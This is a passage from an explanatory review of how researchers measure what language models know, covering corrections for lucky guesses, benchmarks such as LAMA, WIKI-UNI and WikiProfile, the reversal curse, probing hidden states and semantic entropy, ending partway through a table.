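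To check whether the remaining questions were just harder, the researchers built a version of BERT that received numbers derived from the subject's links and mentions in Wikipedia instead of the spelling of the subject's name. Its score fell only slightly, from 29.1% to 28.2%, so the spelling does seem to have been helping the ordinary BERT.

Common answers survive this filtering. On the filtered test, Zhong and colleagues' rule of always giving the most frequent answer scored 23.8%, which was more than the 21.8% they measured for BERT. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, dealt with this by building a new test, WIKI-UNI. It has the same 41 relations as LAMA, but within each relation every answer is correct equally often. They gave both tests to a larger version of BERT:

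| Average over relations | LAMA | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|
| Questions covered by the five most common right answers | 48.0% | 7.8% |
| Questions on which BERT gave one of its own five most common answers | 57.9% | 52.2% |
| BERT's accuracy | 30.4% | 16.5% |

BERT kept giving its favourite answers even though they were now rarely right. Its favourites also depended heavily on the prompt. When Cao and colleagues replaced the subject with a blank, as in "___ was born in", the distribution of answers correlated above 0.6 with the distribution for full sentences in more than half of the relations. Some prompts scored well for the wrong reason. BERT correctly named people's place of *work* 40.3% of the time when prompted with "was born in", but 11.0% of the time with "used to work in", because its favourite answers to the first prompt happened to match the test better. They call this process "guided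 guessing".

That description fits LAMA better than WIKI-UNI. The most common right answer covers only 1.7% of the questions in a typical WIKI-UNI relation, so a model that ignored the subject would score close to zero. Most of the 16.5% must come from the subject, either through its name or through stored facts. Lost guesses may not explain the whole 14-point fall, because a test with balanced answers probably contains more obscure places and people, about which BERT would have stored less.

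### Do larger models guess in the same way?

The nearest thing to a repeat on large models comes from Dong, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models*, who tested 20 models with up to 175 billion parameters. They compare the probability of an answer o, given a subject s and a relation r, with its probability when one of the two is left open:

KaRR = √( P(o|s,r)/P(o|s) × P(o|s,r)/P(o|r) )

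If a model outputs "playwright" as the occupation of nearly everyone, P(o|r) is high and the score for Shakespeare's occupation stays low. A fact counts as known if its score exceeds 22, a threshold set to match human judgements of GPT-2 XL. OPT, the largest model, exceeded the threshold on 23.1% of facts and GPT-2 XL on 12.3%.

Dong and colleagues tested their method on false facts made from answers GPT-2 XL tends to give. Their score wrongly counted 1.9% of these facts as known, compared with 3.8% when the test was whether the answer was the model's first choice and 64.3% when it was whether the answer was in the top ten. The method therefore handles such answers well. It should do less well when a name hints at the answer, because a Japanese-sounding name makes "Japan" more probable than it is for other people, even if the model has stored nothing about the person. The false facts did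 not test for this.

Name clues still influence models' answers. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* used filters that found possible clues behind many of GPT-2 XL's correct completions. It also counted confident answers about invented subjects that a single clue could explain, finding 1,868 from GPT-2 XL and 2,062 from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, so the larger model was no less prone to them.

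In *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (Inoshita, 2026), GPT-4.1-mini picked the right one of 99 nationalities 75.9% of the time when given only a name. The best conventional classifier, which had learned letter patterns from other people's names, was right 48.1% of the time. The language model may know more about naming customs, or it may have recognised some of the people. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) combines recall and guessing by having a model list famous people with the same name and take a vote on their nationalities. The model recalls facts about the namesakes, but its answer about the person in question is still a guess.

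Clues can shape wrong answers too. *NameBERT* (2026) examined 1,041 questions with people's names as answers, taken from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. GPT-4o got 33.6% right. Its wrong names had much the same mix of ethnic origins as the correct ones, as you would expect if it guessed names to suit the question. But the comparison covers only the totals, so it doesn't show whether each wrong name had the same origin as the correct one.

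### Correcting a score for guessing

Suppose a model knows a share K of the answers and always gets those right. It guesses the rest, a share 1 − K, and a guess is right with probability c. Its accuracy a is then

a = K + (1 − K)c

Solving for K gives

K = (a − c)/(1 − c)

Suppose a model names the right birth month for 40% of people. A blind guess has a 1 in 12 chance of being right, or about 0.083, so K = (0.40 − 0.083)/(1 − 0.083), or about 0.35. The other two rows below use the same calculation. All the accuracies are made up for illustration.

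| Question | a | c | K | Share of correct answers that are luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth month | 0.40 | 1/12 | 0.35 | 14% |
| Country, given a telling name | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 38% |
| Exact birthday (day and month) | 0.30 | 1/365 | 0.30 | under 1% |

The country question has by far the best score, with 80 correct answers in 100, but 30 of those are guesses, more than for any other question. The birthday score hardly needs correcting for guesses. *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* (2024) found that models do well on country-related facts and struggle with dates. Guessing may explain some of that gap, but training text may also mention people's countries more often than their birthdays.

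School examiners use the same correction in another form. Each guess is wrong with probability 1 − c, so W wrong answers imply about W × c/(1 − c) correct guesses. With k options, c is 1/k and this becomes W/(k − 1), which is why some exams deduct 1/(k − 1) of a mark for every wrong answer. *STEER-ME* (2025), an economics benchmark, scores models this way. *MuseBench* (2026), an arts benchmark, applies the formula for K to each question separately because the number of options varies. The exam form has the advantage that it still works when a model declines some questions, since a refusal can't be a correct guess.

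*CLADE* (2026) tested whether a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, could pick the disease that a drug treats from five candidates. On facts missing from the drug's Wikipedia article, the model was right 25.1% of the time, against 20% by chance. Correcting for guessing gives K = 0.051/0.80, or about 6%, and *CLADE* concludes that the model "truly knows" that share. This holds only if the model's guesses were blind. If a drug's name hinted at its use, c was above 20% and the true K is lower.

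### Estimating the guess floor

An open question has no fixed number of options from which to calculate c. In the formula, c is the rate at which this particular model guesses correctly about facts it hasn't stored. Each way of estimating that rate accounts for some of the clues that help the model guess but misses others.

The easiest way to estimate how many answers guessing would get right is to score a rule that always gives the most frequent answer. For BERT on LAMA, this yields K = (31.1 − 22.0)/(100 − 22.0), or about 12%. On the version without helpful names, it yields −3%, which is impossible for a share of known facts. BERT evidently did not guess by that rule, and it had no information about which answers were most frequent in the test. Where names help, the same rule can instead underestimate how many answers guessing would get right.

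Another option is to hide the subject, for instance by asking where "she" was born, and mark the model's reply against the real answers. This tests the answers the model favours rather than those most common in the test. *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* (2024) did something similar and found that always giving the answer a prompt favours scores appreciably on LAMA, with or without helpful names, but scores little on WIKI-UNI. Because hiding the subject also hides the name, this estimate leaves out some of the best clues. In *Towards Alleviating the Object Bias in Prompt Tuning-based Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2023), the right answer's rank with the subject hidden correlated only 0.26 with its rank in the full sentence for hand-written prompts, and 0.43 for one kind of automatically tuned prompt. The subject therefore determines much of a model's answer.

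To restore that clue, a tester replaces each real person's name with an invented one from the same tradition and counts how often the model still gives the real person's country. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* used name generators for several languages and checked that no subject in the Wikidata database had the same name. GPT-2 XL confidently answered that the invented Serok Nuvrome was a citizen of Ukraine. A chat model may decline to answer about an unfamiliar name when it would have guessed about a real one, which makes the estimate of correct guesses too low. An invented name can also resemble a famous one and lead the model to give that person's details.

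The remaining approach is to use a model that cannot have seen the fact. The models in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, pretrained on text with masked names, scored 0.7–3.9% on LAMA, while ordinary models of the same sizes scored 12.5–40.3%. The low scores probably understate how often an ordinary model could guess correctly, since always giving the most frequent answer scores 22.0% on LAMA in Zhong and colleagues' version. The masking seems to have removed both the facts and most of what an ordinary model would use to guess well, such as which cities are common birthplaces.

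Questions about events after a model's training cutoff avoid this problem, because the model keeps its general knowledge and lacks only the new fact. *LLMLagBench* (2025) reports that one model earned full marks on 20 of 252 such open questions, or 7.9%, and attributes this to guessing and grading errors. The benchmark was filtered to remove predictable questions, but some remained, such as who won a tennis semi-final between Aryna Sabalenka and Jessica Pegula, which a model has an even chance of guessing. On a less carefully filtered test, a model could score much higher by guessing.

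A test of how often a model guesses correctly has to use new facts, not just new questions. *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge* (2026) gave Qwen2.5-14B 8,950 clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* that aired after the model's training cutoff, and it answered 65% correctly. Most of the clues were presumably about older facts, which the model could have learned in training.

*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) extends the idea to a model trained only on text up to that year. It treats correct answers about later events as a sign that modern text leaked into the training data, although a lucky guess would look the same. It also warns that the test means little unless the model can recall events from before 1913. Similarly, a weak model guesses badly, so its score underestimates how many answers a strong model could guess.

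These choices can matter more than the correction itself. Suppose again that a model names the right country for 80% of people. K is 61% if c is 48.1%, the rate of Inoshita's letter-pattern classifier, but only 17% if c is 75.9%, the rate of GPT-4.1-mini. For questions like this, a single corrected figure is not very informative, and reporting a range from two or three estimates of c would be more honest.

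### Six models without their documents

*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) introduces MADQA, a benchmark of questions about a collection of PDF documents. To see how many questions could be answered without the documents, the researchers gave six leading models only the test questions. They told the models to answer every question, picking at random on yes/no questions and otherwise making their best guess. GPT-5 Mini, one of the six, then sorted the correct answers by type of question.

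| Model | Correct | Yes/no | Choice of two | All other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45 (9.1%) | 16 | 16 | 13 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 47 (9.5%) | 14 | 13 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48 (9.7%) | 13 | 14 | 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53 (10.7%) | 16 | 13 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 (13.1%) | 15 | 17 | 33 |
| GPT-5 | 75 (15.2%) | 19 | 15 | 41 |

Of the 11.2% average, the study attributes about 3 points to luck and the other 8 to facts memorised in training. Both numbers are uncertain. The 3 points are exactly half of the correct answers to yes/no and two-choice questions, but when a guess has an even chance of being right, the expected number of lucky answers equals the number of wrong answers. These two figures agree only if the model recalls a third of the answers. If it recalled none, all of those correct answers would be luck, about 6 points instead of 3. The study reports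 that models score above 50% on these questions, which suggests some recall, but it doesn't give the margin.

The last column is labelled "memorized" in the study, but it holds every other correct answer, including lucky guesses. Some of GPT-5's correct answers must be recall or something close to it. For example, it named John F. Sopko as the US inspector general for Afghanistan's reconstruction, and gave 1934 as the year a restaurant called Chicken Annie's Original opened. Others are less clear, such as its expansion of MOTCA, described in the question as an Afghan ministry, into "Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation". A good guesser might work that out from the letters.

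Still, the number of correct answers to the two-option questions varies little across the six models, from 27 to 34, as one would expect if many were lucky guesses. The number of correct answers to the other questions varies more, from 13 to 41, with GPT-5 well ahead. Stronger models have probably stored more facts, though they may also be better at educated guesses.

### What partial knowledge does to the formula

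The formula assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses it at the rate c. The experiment in *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) nearly meets that condition by design. It tested models that could look up a missing value but sometimes answered without doing so. Each prompt had two hidden versions, one in which the unchecked answer was right and one in which it was wrong, so c was one half. In 64 cases that required a look-up, 54 answers were correct. The formula gives K = (0.84 − 0.50)/0.50, or 0.69, which is 44 cases. In fact, 43 of the correct answers were backed by evidence, and the other 11 were luck.

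Stored facts are rarely so clear-cut. Inoshita found that when GPT-4.1-mini predicted the wrong nationality, its answer still tended to be from the right region. In Zhong and colleagues' examples, BERT answered one automatically tuned prompt with Copenhagen instead of Oslo and Montreal instead of Ottawa. Such near misses suggest that the model has part of the answer, from a clue or a stored fact, and can guess better than chance.

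Suppose a model knows the exact answer for a share K, has partial knowledge of a further share P that lets it guess right with probability p, and guesses the rest at the rate c. Putting the resulting accuracy into the formula gives not K but

K + P(p − c)/(1 − c)

If p is higher than c, the formula counts some partial knowledge as full knowledge. The model that got 40% of birth months right might have recalled the month for 35% of people and guessed at random for the rest. Or it might have recalled the month for only 10% and guessed within the correct three-month season for everyone else, because 0.10 + 0.90 × 1/3 is also 0.40. The formula gives 35% in both cases.

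Asking for the season, a coarser question, separates the two models. The first would be right about 51% of the time (the 35% it knows, plus a quarter of the rest), and the second would be right every time. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (2024) found that accuracy rises sharply when graders accept less specific answers, but warns that such answers are easier to guess. The floor for the season question should therefore be one in four instead of one in twelve.

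Pooling questions that differ in how easy they are to guess causes another error. Suppose half the people in a test have names that hint at the answer, so c is 0.9, and the other half have names that don't help much, so c is 0.1. A model that knows the answers for half of the first group and none of the second scores 95% and 10%, an average of 52.5%. With the average c of 0.5, the formula gives K = 5%. Applying the formula to each group separately gives 50% and 0%, which average to the correct 25%. LAMA mixes relations that differ this much, which is a good reason to correct each one separately.

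The formula also assumes that the model always answers correctly when it knows a fact. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) found that many wrong closed-book answers become correct when the model is given the first token of the correct answer. If the model had stored some of those facts all along, K would underestimate what it has stored, even with a perfect estimate of c.

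## Can a wrong answer hide a fact the model has stored?

Suppose someone asks a model which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and it names a band other than Oasis. The model may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored it and failed to produce it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, compare the first case to an empty shelf and the second to a lost key. An accuracy score counts both simply as errors, but more training text or a larger model can fix the first, while the second calls for better ways of using what the model already holds.

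### How WikiProfile tells a missing fact from an unrecalled one

The researchers built a benchmark called WikiProfile from 2,150 Wikipedia facts, with ten questions about each. They chose Wikipedia because developers very probably train models on it. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. The page mentions the band before the bassist, so the answer to a direct question is the bassist and the answer to a reverse question is the band.

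1. Two tasks test storage. In one, the model gets the opening of the Wikipedia page, cut off just before "Bobby Paterson", and has to continue it. In the other, a direct question replaces the unfinished sentence.
2. Four questions test recall without that text. Two are direct and two are reverse, and each direction has one question in the page's wording and one in everyday wording.
3. Multiple-choice versions of those four questions test whether the model recognises the answer.

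The model answers everything eight times at a temperature of 1, and a second language model grades the answers. With c correct and i incorrect answers, the grade for a question is

g = c/(c + i)

A fact counts as stored if g is above 0.5 on either storage task, and as known only if g is above 0.5 on all four recall questions. The formula leaves out partial answers and refusals, so a model that declined seven times and answered correctly once would get a full grade. The researchers report that such replies make up under 5% of the total.

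They test storage with thinking switched off, so that the model can't write out an inference, and test recall both with and without thinking. The results sort each fact into one of five profiles. For the Oasis fact, assuming a page that mentions the band first, they would be:

| Profile | Storage tasks | The four recall questions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Names the Boardwalk | All right without thinking |
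| Recall with thinking | Names the Boardwalk | All right only with thinking |
| Recall failure | Names the Boardwalk | At least one wrong, even with thinking |
| Inference without encoding | Fails | All right only with thinking |
| Encoding failure | Fails | At least one wrong, even with thinking |

The wrong band in the opening example therefore fits four of the five profiles. If the model can't continue the page with "Boardwalk" and thinking doesn't help, it probably hasn't stored the fact. If it can continue the page, it has stored the fact, and we still need to test whether thinking helps it answer "Oasis".

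### What the 13 models had stored

| Profile | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| Recall with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Recall failure | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
| Inference without encoding | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Encoding failure | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% | 85.2% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 98% and 95% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall 26% and 34% of all the facts despite having stored them. Most of these models' errors on WikiProfile are failures to recall stored facts.

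In Google's open Gemma 3 family, larger models seem to have been better at both storing facts and recalling them, although Calderon and colleagues also conclude that making a model larger helps it store more facts without necessarily improving its recall. The largest model had stored five times as many facts as the smallest, and direct recall rose from about 6% to 47% of stored facts. Recall failures also rose, from 13% to 32% of all facts, but the largest model had many more stored facts that it could fail to recall.

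A fact counts as "not recalled" even if the model fails only one of the four questions about it. Among the stored facts that GPT-5 could not recall without thinking, it failed only the reverse questions for 52%, only the direct ones for 23% and both for 26%. So for about half of these facts, GPT-5 would have correctly answered a question asked in the usual direction.

Stored facts are harder to recall when they are rare. The researchers compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. GPT-5 had stored 98% of the popular facts and 91% of the rare ones, but it directly recalled 78% of the stored popular facts and only 53% of the stored rare ones. Earlier work had mostly attributed errors about obscure subjects to missing knowledge. However, page views are only a rough guide to how often a fact occurs in training text, and even the rare facts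 in this comparison come from Wikipedia. The model may well not have stored a fact that appears only in one small-town newspaper.

### Could the opening of the page give the answer away?

These results depend on the storage tasks, and a page's opening, typically about 100 words long, contains many cues. The opening for Love and Money gives the year, the city, the style of music and the names of three other members. A model that had never stored the bassist's name could still narrow the answer to Scottish bassists of the 1980s. If it then guessed right, the test would count a missing fact as stored, and any later wrong answer would look like a recall failure.

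The researchers took precautions against guessing. They had a language model build the benchmark and told it to pick only answers that were absent from the preceding text and hard for a reader to guess. Its checks kept 12,031 of 33,709 candidates. The researchers also required more than half of the gradable answers to be right, which makes blind luck unlikely. When they raised this threshold from 0.5 to 0.99, GPT-5 still met it for about 91% of facts. But a confident educated guess can pass every time, and a model can make one without writing out any reasoning.

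Gemma 3 1B passed the storage test on only 14% of facts, so a weak model can rarely pass by guessing from the page openings. GPT-5 guesses far better, so it could pass this way more often. Testing it on pages about events after its training cutoff would measure how often it does.

Guessing would change the main finding only if GPT-5 could guess much more than half of the facts it had not stored. Suppose it could guess half of them from the opening of the page. The correction for guessing then gives (0.953 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), so the model would have stored 91% of the facts instead of 95%. If all the facts wrongly counted as stored were among those it failed to recall directly, the share of facts it had stored but did not directly recall would fall from 34% to 29%.

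The test can also miss facts. A model may have learned something from another website and be unable to continue this particular page.

### Why a fact can be harder to recall backwards

A model that can say where Oasis played their first gig may still be unable to say which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. Researchers call this the reversal curse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) stresses that a test of the curse needs a valid reversal, and swapping two names doesn't always produce one. The film *There's Still Tomorrow* premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, but other films may have premiered there too, so WikiProfile adds the director's name to the reverse question.

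On stored facts, GPT-5 answered 83% of direct and 74% of reverse questions without thinking. Twelve of the 13 models showed a clear gap of this kind. (The storage tasks ask for the same answer as the direct questions, which could bias the comparison, but the gap remained when the researchers included all facts.)

Word order in the training text seems to be the main cause of reversal failures. In the controlled experiments in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), models that had seen facts in both orders were nearly equally accurate in both directions. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) derives the effect mathematically for a simplified model. If that model sees only "A, then B", training strengthens the weights that lead from A to B and leaves those from B to A at zero.

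Calderon and colleagues dispute that the backward link is missing, at least for facts like those in WikiProfile. When they offered four answer options, nine models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well or slightly worse. They argue that a model with no backward link should struggle with reverse questions whether or not it is given options, so the problem must be recall.

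The multiple-choice result may have another explanation. With "Oasis" among the options, a model can use the forward link and check where each band first played. The reverse questions may also have had easier wrong options. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, provide some evidence for separate forward and reverse links. They found that training models to fill in masked words reduced the reversal curse only when the models had to predict the first entity as well as the second. The models' internal states also looked more like two separate entries than one fact readable from both ends. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that reversal failures persist in models that can attend to text on both sides of a gap.

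A model that names the Boardwalk when asked about Oasis has stored the fact under either account, so failing the reverse question is a failure of recall. The remedy depends on which account is right, because a missing backward link calls for training text in the other order, while a recall problem might need only more reasoning before the model answers.

### How thinking recovers a fact

Thinking raised GPT-5's recall of stored facts by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 points on direct ones, which cut the gap between the two from 9 points to 2. It also helped more with rare facts (26 points) than with popular ones (16 points). In models trained to think before answering, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not directly recalled, but only 5–20% of those that had failed the storage test.

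Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations. Thinking might produce more varied answers, making it more likely that one is right. It might let the model work out the answer from other facts. Or it might help the model find the stored fact. They reject the first because answers to the same question became more consistently correct with thinking. They prefer the third to the second because each question concerns a single fact and needs no chain of reasoning, and because thinking helped so much more when the fact was stored. That contrast supports the third explanation but doesn't prove it, because a fact that is easy to infer could pass the storage test and also be easier to answer with thinking. As the researchers acknowledge, a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it.

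In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied how thinking could help with such simple questions. They used models whose thinking users can turn on or off without changing the parameters. In one experiment, they replaced all of Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking text with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. This raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, which asks about Wikidata facts. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the extra computation appears to help even when the text contains no useful information. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit shrank beyond about 2,000 tokens of filler.

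The content of the thinking matters as well. With thinking off, the model wrongly named "Jitari Malla" as the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one, Birendra. The researchers then turned thinking off again and gave the model that list without the statement that named the tenth king. It still answered correctly, but when given filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

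Recalling related facts while thinking helps a model answer only if those facts are right. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of final answers were correct when every checked fact in the thinking was true, compared with 32.2% when at least one was false. Part of this difference arises because hard questions produce more errors in both the thinking and the final answer, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

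Gekhman and colleagues also report that thinking greatly increased the share of questions that a model got right at least once in up to 100 attempts. This is weaker evidence of recall than the improvement in single answers, because a model with that many attempts has more chances to guess correctly. But thinking could also improve single answers by making a model better at guessing.

### Can a model rank a right answer first and never say it?

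Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for stored facts without waiting for the model to state them. They collected many candidate answers to a question, scored each one, and measured knowledge as

K = correctly ordered pairs / all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

This K describes the answers to one question and is unrelated to the K in the correction for guessing. They calculated this K with three scores based on the model's output probabilities, and again with a probe that reads its hidden states. They say the model has hidden knowledge when the probe ranks the answers better than all three output scores do.

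One question asks which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma 2 9B's candidates included two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs:

| Score | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Probability of writing the answer | 3 of 8 |
| The same, adjusted for the answer's length | 2 of 8 |
| Probability of "True" when asked whether the answer is correct | 5 of 8 |
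| Probe on the hidden states | 8 of 8 |

The full study covered about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, chosen because the answers are hard to guess. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and added the correct answer if it was missing. The probe's K was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best output score. The gap was 57% for Gemma 2 but only 14% for Llama 3, which was better at judging answers when asked about them directly.

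For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Yet for 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one although the model had never produced it. The figure falls to 7.2% when counting only questions where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%. Sampling more answers would rarely produce these correct answers. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, and adding the correct answers to the samples raised it to 32.0%.

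A model can rank the right answer highly without having stored the fact. Given a book with a French title and a choice between an American and a French author, it could prefer the right one because of the language. Such cues are much less helpful for ranking the right answer above a long list of plausible wrong ones, and Gekhman and colleagues argue that a model that does so probably knows the fact. They point out that classifying single answers as right or wrong would be weaker evidence, because a model can tell that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one.

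Some of what a probe detects may not be specific to the model. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) compared probes on a model's own hidden states with probes on those of other models. On factual questions where the models' results differed, a model's own states were only about 5% better than other models' states at predicting whether its answer was correct. The other models had presumably learned much of the same information, such as which answers are plausible.

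Knowledge can also look hidden because researchers read the output too crudely. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a model answered yes to every item in a yes/no test and so scored exactly 50%. But the difference between its scores for "yes" and "no" ranked valid items above invalid ones almost 89% of the time, and moving the threshold for a yes raised accuracy to 81%. *Inside-Out* avoids this error because it compares rankings, which need no threshold. However, it tested only three output scores, and a better one could narrow the gap.

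### Is a correct runner-up a fact or a well-spread guess?

A simpler approach is to look at the model's other high-probability tokens. Asked for the capital of Washington state, a model may answer "Seattle" while giving "Olympia" a high probability. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024; accepted at ICLR 2026) counts a fact as retained if a match for the correct answer is among the k most probable tokens. Hits@k is the share of questions that meet this criterion.

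The scores rise steeply with k. Llama 3 8B scored 48.3% on Hits@5 and 90.5% on Hits@100 for facts about the most popular subjects in DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia. (The paper's summary gives 57.9% for Hits@5 on DBpedia, but its detailed results range from 36.9% to 48.3%.) The researchers conclude that models hold far more facts than their answers show.

But a model can also get a hit by spreading its guesses. If it ranked the twelve months at random, its top five would include the right one 42% of the time. With m equally likely answers, random guessing gives an expected Hits@k of k/m. When the answer is a country or a language, a hundred tokens can cover most of the ones a person would think of. Hits@k therefore needs its own correction for guessing, which grows with k.

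The matching rule adds to the problem. A token counts as a match if it shares three consecutive characters with the answer. "San" would therefore match both San Diego and San Francisco, and "196" would match any year in the 1960s.

Tao and colleagues argue that Hits@k measures real knowledge because the gap between Hits@k and answer accuracy appears in every domain and because models rank differently on the two measures. Both patterns would also appear if Hits@k rewarded guessing. On facts about popular books, Llama 3 8B scored 67.8% at k = 100, while the much larger Llama 3 70B scored only 44.2%. The smaller model probably scored higher because it spread its probability over more book-related tokens, not because it had stored more about books.

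Their best evidence comes from making the model continue from its most probable informative token when it had answered "unsure". This raised Llama 3 70B's accuracy on the popular DBpedia subjects from 11.2% to 23.0%, but Mistral 7B gained only 0.2 points. A complete correct answer is better evidence of a stored fact than three matching letters, but the correct forced answers also include lucky guesses.

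Rewording the question would be a useful check where names don't help, because a stored fact should reappear among the model's top answers, while a blind guess should be replaced by different answers.

### Wrong answers that another wording corrects

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) repeat questions that a model got wrong, varying the wording, instructions and sampling settings without adding hints. If any version brings out the right answer, they call the original error a semantic illusion. The name comes from the question of how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, to which many people answer two although they know it was Noah. If no version succeeds, they classify the error as expressed uncertainty when the model expresses doubt at least once, and as a confabulation when it never does.

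Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B answered closed-book trivia questions. With ten rewordings, 62% of errors were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. When one of the instructions allowed "I don't know", most confabulations became expressed uncertainty, while the share of semantic illusions hardly changed.

Some of these successes may be lucky guesses rather than signs of a stored fact. More than half of the wrong answers were labelled semantic illusions, but the label requires only one correct answer across 30 rewordings. For the median semantic illusion, Gemma answered correctly only 17% of the time and Llama 13%. A model choosing at random among eight plausible answers would also be right about 13% of the time. The researchers checked that the rewordings did not make the correct answer more probable on average, so hints in the wording don't explain the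 successes, but chance still could.

They describe the confabulation rate as an upper limit on inaccessible knowledge, because trying more rewordings of the question can only move errors out of that group. But lucky guesses also move errors out, so the true share of facts the model can't produce could be higher than this rate.

Methods that use a model's uncertainty to find and repair errors corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged, but only 4% of the confabulations. This fits the idea that the model can retrieve the facts behind semantic illusions. But the same difference would appear if the model just had a better chance of guessing those answers correctly.

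In WikiProfile's 104 comparisons, Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between questions in Wikipedia's wording and questions in everyday wording. This is compatible with the findings above because the comparisons used overall success rates. If rewording turns ten wrong answers into right ones and ten right answers into wrong ones, the rate stays the same. The study's majority rule would also reject most of the facts behind semantic illusions, where the right answer turns up about one time in seven. The rule is the safer choice for showing that a fact is stored, but it will miss some stored facts that the model rarely produces.

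### When the grader rejects a right answer

Sometimes the model recalls the fact and the grader marks its answer wrong. Calderon and colleagues compared their main grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a GPT-5 grader on 4,160 responses. For a question about how many iPhone 11s had been sold by March 2022, the answer key gives 159.2 million, but the GPT-5 grader marked "approximately 160 million units" as incorrect. It also rejected an answer that Heinrich Greinacher "discovered" a circuit, because the question was about who developed it.

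The two graders agreed on 98.2% of responses, and on about 0.1% one marked the answer correct and the other marked it incorrect. Both used the same answer key, however, so their agreement can't reveal mistakes in it. The researchers therefore inspected 237 facts for which four leading models had all failed at least one question, and removed 43 as low quality. They also checked 50 facts on which three of the four models had failed, and found three errors.

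Small grading errors matter more when a fact has to pass several questions. Suppose a grader wrongly rejects a model's usual answer to 2% of questions. Sampling eight times doesn't help if the model words its answer the same way each time. If the errors are independent, about 8% of known facts will fail at least one of the four recall questions (1 − 0.98⁴). The storage test requires a correct answer to only one of two questions, so the same grader would hide a stored fact 0.04% of the time (0.02²). Strict grading therefore makes known facts look like recall failures, but rarely like encoding failures.

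Grading by exact match can also exaggerate hidden knowledge. For the Volvo B58, the answer key says "Volvo Buses", but the model only ever produced "Volvo". Gekhman and colleagues used a language model as a judge, and it accepted both. An exact-match grader would have marked "Volvo" wrong. The model's probability of writing each answer would then have ranked none of the five pairs of right and wrong answers correctly, while the probe would have ranked all five correctly. The model would also have been counted as wrong in all 1,000 attempts at the question.

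## Does giving the same answer every time show that the model knows it?

If a model has stored someone's birthday, it should name the same day every time it is asked. If it has stored nothing and picks among all 365 days with equal probability, its answers should vary. The chance that at least two of ten such guesses match is about 12%, and the chance that all ten match is (1/365)⁹, effectively zero. Ten identical answers therefore rule out random guessing of this kind, but the model could still be giving a default guess, such as 1 January for anyone whose birthday it hasn't stored.

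The test also depends on how the software picks tokens. At temperature 0, a model repeats its answer whether or not it has stored the fact, and other low temperatures make repetition more likely. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives one birthplace a probability of 90% and another 10%. Fifteen samples will all name the first birthplace 21% of the time at that temperature, but 83% of the time at 0.5.

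### Measuring disagreement by meaning

Comparing replies word for word would exaggerate disagreement, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group the answers by meaning first:

1. The model answers the question ten times at a temperature of 1. It also answers once at 0.1, and the researchers grade that answer.
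2. A second language model checks whether two answers imply each other in the context of the question. If they do, they go into the same group.
3. The probabilities of the answers in each group c are added up and rescaled to give P(c), so that all the groups together sum to one.
4. Semantic entropy is the entropy over the groups, SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c).

When the model's probabilities are unavailable, the share of samples in each group can stand in for P(c), and this version performed about as well. It gives the following results for ten samples:

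| How the samples split | Calculation | Semantic entropy | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten agree | −ln 1 | 0 | 1 |
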